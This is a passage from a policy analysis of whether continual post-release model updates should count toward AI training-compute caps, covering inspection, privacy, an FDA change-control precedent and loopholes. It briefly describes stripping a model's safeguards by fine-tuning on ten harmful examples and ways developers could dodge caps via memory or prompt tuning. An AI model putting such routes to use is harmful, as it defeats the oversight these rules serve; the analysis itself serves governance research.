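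The secure facility could hide the text from the inspector and report only whether the results match. But the company would have to store the text until the inspector has chosen a sample, even if users want it deleted. Under the system that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the company must keep everything the device fingerprints for as long as the agreement requires, including the 99 per cent of conversations it never trains on.

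Sampling more often would shorten the time the company has to keep the data. An inspector could choose 25 of each month's 146 updates, re-run them, and then let the company delete that month's data. That still gives 300 checks a year, but the company would keep most conversations for only about a month. A user's request to delete a conversation would have to wait until the re-runs were done, or the inspector would have to accept that some updates can't be repeated exactly.

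Removing the text from the records might not be enough to protect users. Cursor records which groups of weights handled each token in its simulated sessions, and re-running a live update might require the same records. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from this kind of information. An inspector should therefore treat those records like the conversations themselves.

Detectors that read only temperature, power and memory use are much less intrusive, but they can't measure the size of an update. A sensible inspector would use them first and ask to see conversations only when an alarm or a gap in the log needs explaining. Baker and colleagues would also protect privacy by limiting verification to large-scale computing. A cap that covers jobs on 130 chips gives up part of that protection.

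### Devices outside data centres

Phones and home computers are the hardest to inspect. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider doing so morally undesirable. Inspectors may not need to monitor phones whose adapters a developer merges. Each adapter has to pass through the developer's network before the merge, so an inspector could count adapters there and assume a generous maximum for the compute used to train each one.

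For the phone in the earlier example, a million adapters would represent 2.9 × 10²² FLOP of training after a year. Even if the inspector assumed ten times as much training, the total would be 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of a 10²⁴ cap, excluding the base model. The inspector would need better figures only if the merge were much larger or the base model were already close to the cap.

This doesn't work for people who download an open model and train it on their own equipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running all year at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twice the draft's limit for a single post-training run and as much as about 210 Composer updates use. However, a model as large as Composer wouldn't fit in their memory at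 two bytes per weight. A limit of eight chips would halve the FLOP available, but it would also require inspectors to visit many more universities and small companies.

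## Should recurring updates count at all?

Verifying every update would require trusted counters, re-runs and stored conversations, even though each update uses only about one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. That effort makes sense only if the updates matter. A government could count every update, count none, or count only those that are large or make the model more capable. It could also regulate something other than training compute instead.

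### Count every update

If a government believes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are too dangerous to build, it has no reason to accept one just because the developer did half the training after release. In the earlier worked example, updates would account for almost half of the model's training by the end of five years. A cap that ignored updates would limit only the training done before release.

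Counting every update is also simple. Nobody has to judge whether an update is important, and a developer that logs its training jobs already has the compute figures.

Heim and Koessler's argument about thresholds is also a good argument against counting every update. They argue that regulators should use a crude measure of risk only for provisional requirements that are cheap to meet, and use better measures for strict requirements. A cap that counts every update uses a very crude measure to decide when a company must stop maintaining its product. Teaching a coding model about a new software library may take as much compute as making it better at breaking into computers. The compute total also keeps rising when an update mostly replaces what earlier ones taught.

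This argument is stronger against caps in general than against counting updates, because pre-training compute is a crude measure too, and anyone who supports a cap has already accepted that. A more relevant question is whether a FLOP of later training does as much as a FLOP of pre-training.

### How much capability does later training add?

A FLOP of later training sometimes improves a model far more than a FLOP of pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite improvements after pre-training that are equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, a range that comes from 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues and others. If those improvements took as little compute as ordinary fine-tuning, 1 per cent more compute would achieve what would otherwise take 400 to 1,900 per cent more, so each FLOP of later training would be worth 400 to 1,900 FLOP of pre-training. That is probably too high,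 because part of the research behind the range concerns models that use more compute for each answer, which isn't training.

In a more recent example, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional training in reasoning. It estimates that this training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because o1-high also uses more compute to answer each question.

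The table adds three cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Compute for later training | Reported gain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-high against GPT-4o | Probably under 10% of pre-training | 48% to 77% on hard science questions, 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems | More compute per answer |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 20% of pre-training | 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition | Reasoning training also lengthens answers |
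| Fan and colleagues' best weight edit | A few hours on one chip | 57.2% to 63.8% on mathematics problems | One family of models, no known replication |
| Composer 1.5's live updates | Not published | 2.28% more edits kept | Unknown number of updates |

In the first two rows, developers taught a model a new skill, reasoning at length before answering. Recurring updates usually repeat one kind of training on a model that can already do its job, so they may add much less. Cursor's modest results suggest this. The pace of updates may matter too. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's improvement took 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If each of Composer's five-hour cycles were one step, Composer would need more than four and a half years to complete 8,000, although its steps may be larger.

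How much a FLOP improves a model therefore depends heavily on what the developer uses it to teach. This supports counting updates, because a cap that leaves them out might not cover the most productive training. It also means a regulator can't tell from an update's compute how much more capable the update made the model.

### Count none of them

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to measure only the large pre-training run, partly because fine-tuning used comparatively little compute. That is no longer true of some leading products. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would grow from a tenth of pre-training compute to match it in about four to seven months. Growth this fast can't last long, because developers would run out of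 chips. But by 2026, Cursor attributed 85 per cent of the compute behind Composer 2.5 to its own additional training.

Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might become less important, but they expected any change to be gradual. OpenAI announced o1 the same year Heim and Koessler published their paper.

Their scientific argument, that scaling laws don't cover the combined total, has held up better. Epoch AI agrees that the effects of different kinds of training, and how they interact, are poorly understood. That is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the total, but a weaker reason to leave out later training, since the total could then be an even worse guide to what the model can do.

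Heim and Koessler also worried about the burden of re-measuring when many companies fine-tune another company's pre-trained model, because each would have to measure, report and perhaps evaluate its own version. A company that updates its own product only has to add a line to a log. Evaluating every version would still be impractical, so their advice on testing remains useful. They recommend first testing the pre-trained model with fine-tuning and other enhancements, to find out as much as possible about what it can do, and then testing enhanced versions periodically and whenever one amounts to a new model family.

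A government could follow Heim and Koessler's advice without ignoring later training altogether, because they suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold. Suppose a government wants no model to be more capable than one pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and expects later training to improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute would. It could cap pre-training at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and not count updates, so inspectors would never need to examine them.

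The margin is hard to choose. If later training were equivalent to a 20-fold increase, the cap would have to be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter as high. The right margin would also change over time, because developers would do more of any training that didn't count. A margin based on fine-tuning that takes 1 per cent of pre-training compute would be unreliable for a product like Composer 2.5, where later training took more than five times as much compute as training the original model. And the lower cap would be unfair to developers who never update their models.

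### Count only the updates that matter

A compromise would be to exempt routine updates, and the simplest way to identify them is by size. A regulator could ignore any update below 10²² FLOP, as long as it added up small updates over time so that a company couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large one.

But an update can be dangerous without being large. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that they could remove safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards by accident. On a model with Composer's 32 billion active weights, ten passes over ten examples of 500 tokens each would take

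6 × 32 billion × 50,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

This is a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the illustrative Composer update. Counting every update wouldn't solve the problem either, because the change would use only a billionth of a 10²⁵ cap.

Wilf-Townsend distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Qi and colleagues mostly changed what a model tends to do, by getting it to use abilities it already had. A compute cap is meant to limit abilities, so its supporters could reasonably leave changes in tendencies to other rules.

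Fan and colleagues' experiment is harder to dismiss, because their edit made the model better at mathematics. If the chip was an H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, five hours of work would come to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundredth of a Composer update. A minimum size for counted updates would exempt an edit like this.

Repeated tests would be a more direct way to find updates that increase capability, but the gain from one update may be too small to measure. Suppose a model answers about 60 per cent of a test's 500 questions correctly. If the two versions' mistakes are independent, two equally good versions will score within

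1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points, of each other 95 per cent of the time. If each update adds 0.05 points, comparing a version with the one before it will show only noise. But a month of 146 updates adds 7.3 points, which a comparison with the version from the start of the month would probably detect. A regulator should therefore compare new versions with the last one it evaluated.

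### A precedent in medical software

A regulator could also approve a series of updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that use AI.

Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

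- A description of the planned changes. It should include how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will affect every device or only those used at certain sites or for certain patients.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The manufacturer has to set the pass marks in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will control the risks.

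The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the agency's summary of the new edition lists the same three parts. The guidance is based on a binding law but isn't itself binding.

The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. Manufacturers must keep test data separate from training data. The device's intended use has to stay the same. A manufacturer that wants to change the plan generally needs to apply again. If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

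*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it rules out). The developers made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

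The law also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application. An AI regulator could use the same principle to choose which version of a model to compare updates with.

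For a product like Composer, a plan might allow one method of training on user reactions, with up to 150 updates and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total each month. Updates within the plan wouldn't count against the cap unless periodic tests showed a significant increase in capability. This could exempt most maintenance but still count a long series of improvements.

An FDA plan has to show that a device remains safe and effective, so manufacturers want high scores on its tests. But a plan under a compute cap would also need upper limits on abilities such as hacking, and developers would benefit from low scores on tests of those abilities. Somebody other than the developer should therefore run those tests.

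The medical precedent is also weaker for models that update several times a day. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on overseeing medical AI that changes over time, reports that more than 1,500 medical devices using machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026. But manufacturers generally keep these models fixed after authorisation and validate any later change before releasing it. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it suggests setting boundaries for them and warns that they are more complex. *AEGIS* also points out that the agency's database of harmful incidents can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because manufacturers don't have to report one.

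General-purpose models would be harder to fit into such a plan because they have no single intended use. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices based on generative AI. In its discussion paper, the agency acknowledges that the intended use of such devices can be hard to confine, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That monitoring may also need to cover the general-purpose model inside the device, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is only a basis for discussion, but if the FDA has trouble defining the purpose of a medical chatbot, an AI regulator would have more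 trouble with a model that writes code, poems and legal letters.

### Regulate something other than training compute

Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could weaken any rule that treats a model as a finished product. Compute measured before release would become a less reliable guide to what the model can do, and safety tests would go out of date. For example, a model that evaluators found unable to help anyone build a biological weapon might later gain that ability by accident through ordinary work at a pharmaceutical company.

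Some policy researchers would rather regulate AI companies than individual models, so that the rules cover how a company manages risk in everything it develops. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could undermine this approach too. He imagines a developer that successfully trains its model not to discriminate by race. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent didn't intend this and probably lacks the expertise to notice or prevent it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Today, AI developers are an obvious target for regulation because they usually have both the expertise and the control.

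This argument is persuasive for models that learn separately from each user, but it doesn't apply to Composer. Cursor chooses the training data, runs and tests every update, and can reverse one that goes wrong. Company-based rules would suit this arrangement well. They could cover how Cursor chooses its rewards and tests, since those choices affect what Composer learns but have little effect on the FLOP count. Wilf-Townsend calls predictions about continual learning speculative, and says there are plenty of other reasons to regulate companies.

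He expects self-changing models to create pressure for continuous monitoring. Monitoring could catch problems that a compute cap misses, such as a small update that removes a model's safeguards. It could also cover abilities that come from outside the weights. Ansari argues that tools and a lasting memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent, but every threshold he examined ignores compute used after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) proposes that regulators monitor data, serving compute and new algorithms, and require more transparency from developers.

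But Caputo also notes that regulators would lose some advantages by moving away from pre-training. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, and their results are fairly predictable, so regulators can focus on a few wealthy companies and leave users alone. Continuous monitoring could involve everyone who uses a model. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns. Ansari considers privacy a bigger obstacle here than in overseeing training, because inspectors would see people's requests.

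A cap is meant to stop developers from creating a dangerous model at all, while monitoring can detect dangerous abilities only after a model has acquired them. By then, someone may have copied the weights.

### When safety fixes use up the allowance

If every update counts, safety training uses up the same allowance as training that makes the model more capable. Suppose the company in the worked case adds safety examples to every update, increasing the compute it uses by 10 per cent. Under a lifetime total, it would reach the cap after 6.4 months instead of 7.1, so it could keep updating its product for nearly three weeks longer by leaving the safety examples out.

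An exemption for safety training would remove that incentive, but it would be hard to enforce. During post-training, developers teach models both to refuse harmful requests and to solve difficult problems, sometimes with the same methods. Some training also improves both safety and capability. For example, a model that learns to recognise malicious code so that it can refuse to write it may also become better at writing it.

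An urgent fix may need little compute, which makes the problem smaller. Training a model of Composer's size on 100 million tokens of safety examples would take 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fiftieth of an ordinary update. A small reserve for repairs, like the one suggested earlier, could cover thousands of such fixes. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary training can weaken safeguards by accident, so freezing the model may also reduce the need for repairs.

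Other fixes don't change the model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, but controls outside it can remain in place. A company that had reached its cap could still add a filter to block dangerous requests and answers. The filter might be a trained model too, but it could be much smaller and have its own compute total. Filters can't fix everything, though. If an agent has learned to take reckless shortcuts during long tasks, the company may need to retrain it.

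### When learning moves into external memory

A cap on weight changes also gives developers a reason to store what a model learns as text. Suppose a company reaches its cap and, instead of retraining, adds 2,000 tokens of accumulated notes to every request. With 32 billion active weights, processing the notes takes 1.28 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per request. At 100 million requests a day, that comes to 1.28 × 10²² FLOP, nearly three times as much as a day of Composer updates. The company might still find this worthwhile, because none of the compute would count. If every request used the same notes, the server could reuse its earlier results and avoid most of this compute.

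A company can also improve a product without changing the model's weights, either by giving the model tools or by using more compute for each answer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 performs substantially better with tools than without them. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that every tenfold increase in serving compute is worth roughly a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. With 10,000 times as much serving compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷. Ord cautions that many methods stop helping well before that point. His estimate is for models that work longer on a problem, so it may not apply to models that read stored notes.

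Memory can't replace every kind of training. The Georgia Tech and Mind Lab work described earlier suggests that stored text works better for facts than for skills. If a cap counted updates, developers would therefore probably move facts and preferences into memory before they moved skills.

That change would have some benefits. Inspectors can read stored text, users can ask a company to delete it, and the weights that evaluators tested stay the same. But a company could replace its model and give the new one all the old stored text, and none of the compute that produced that text would count toward the new model's total.

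Some methods fall between memory and training. Prompt tuning, for example, keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a short list of numbers that the model processes as if they were text. A cap that covered only changes to the original weights would not count this training, even though it uses a backward pass, as ordinary training does. The cap could instead cover any stored numbers that a computer adjusts to improve the model's performance. It would still exclude ordinary notes, so evaluators should test the product with its memory and tools switched on.
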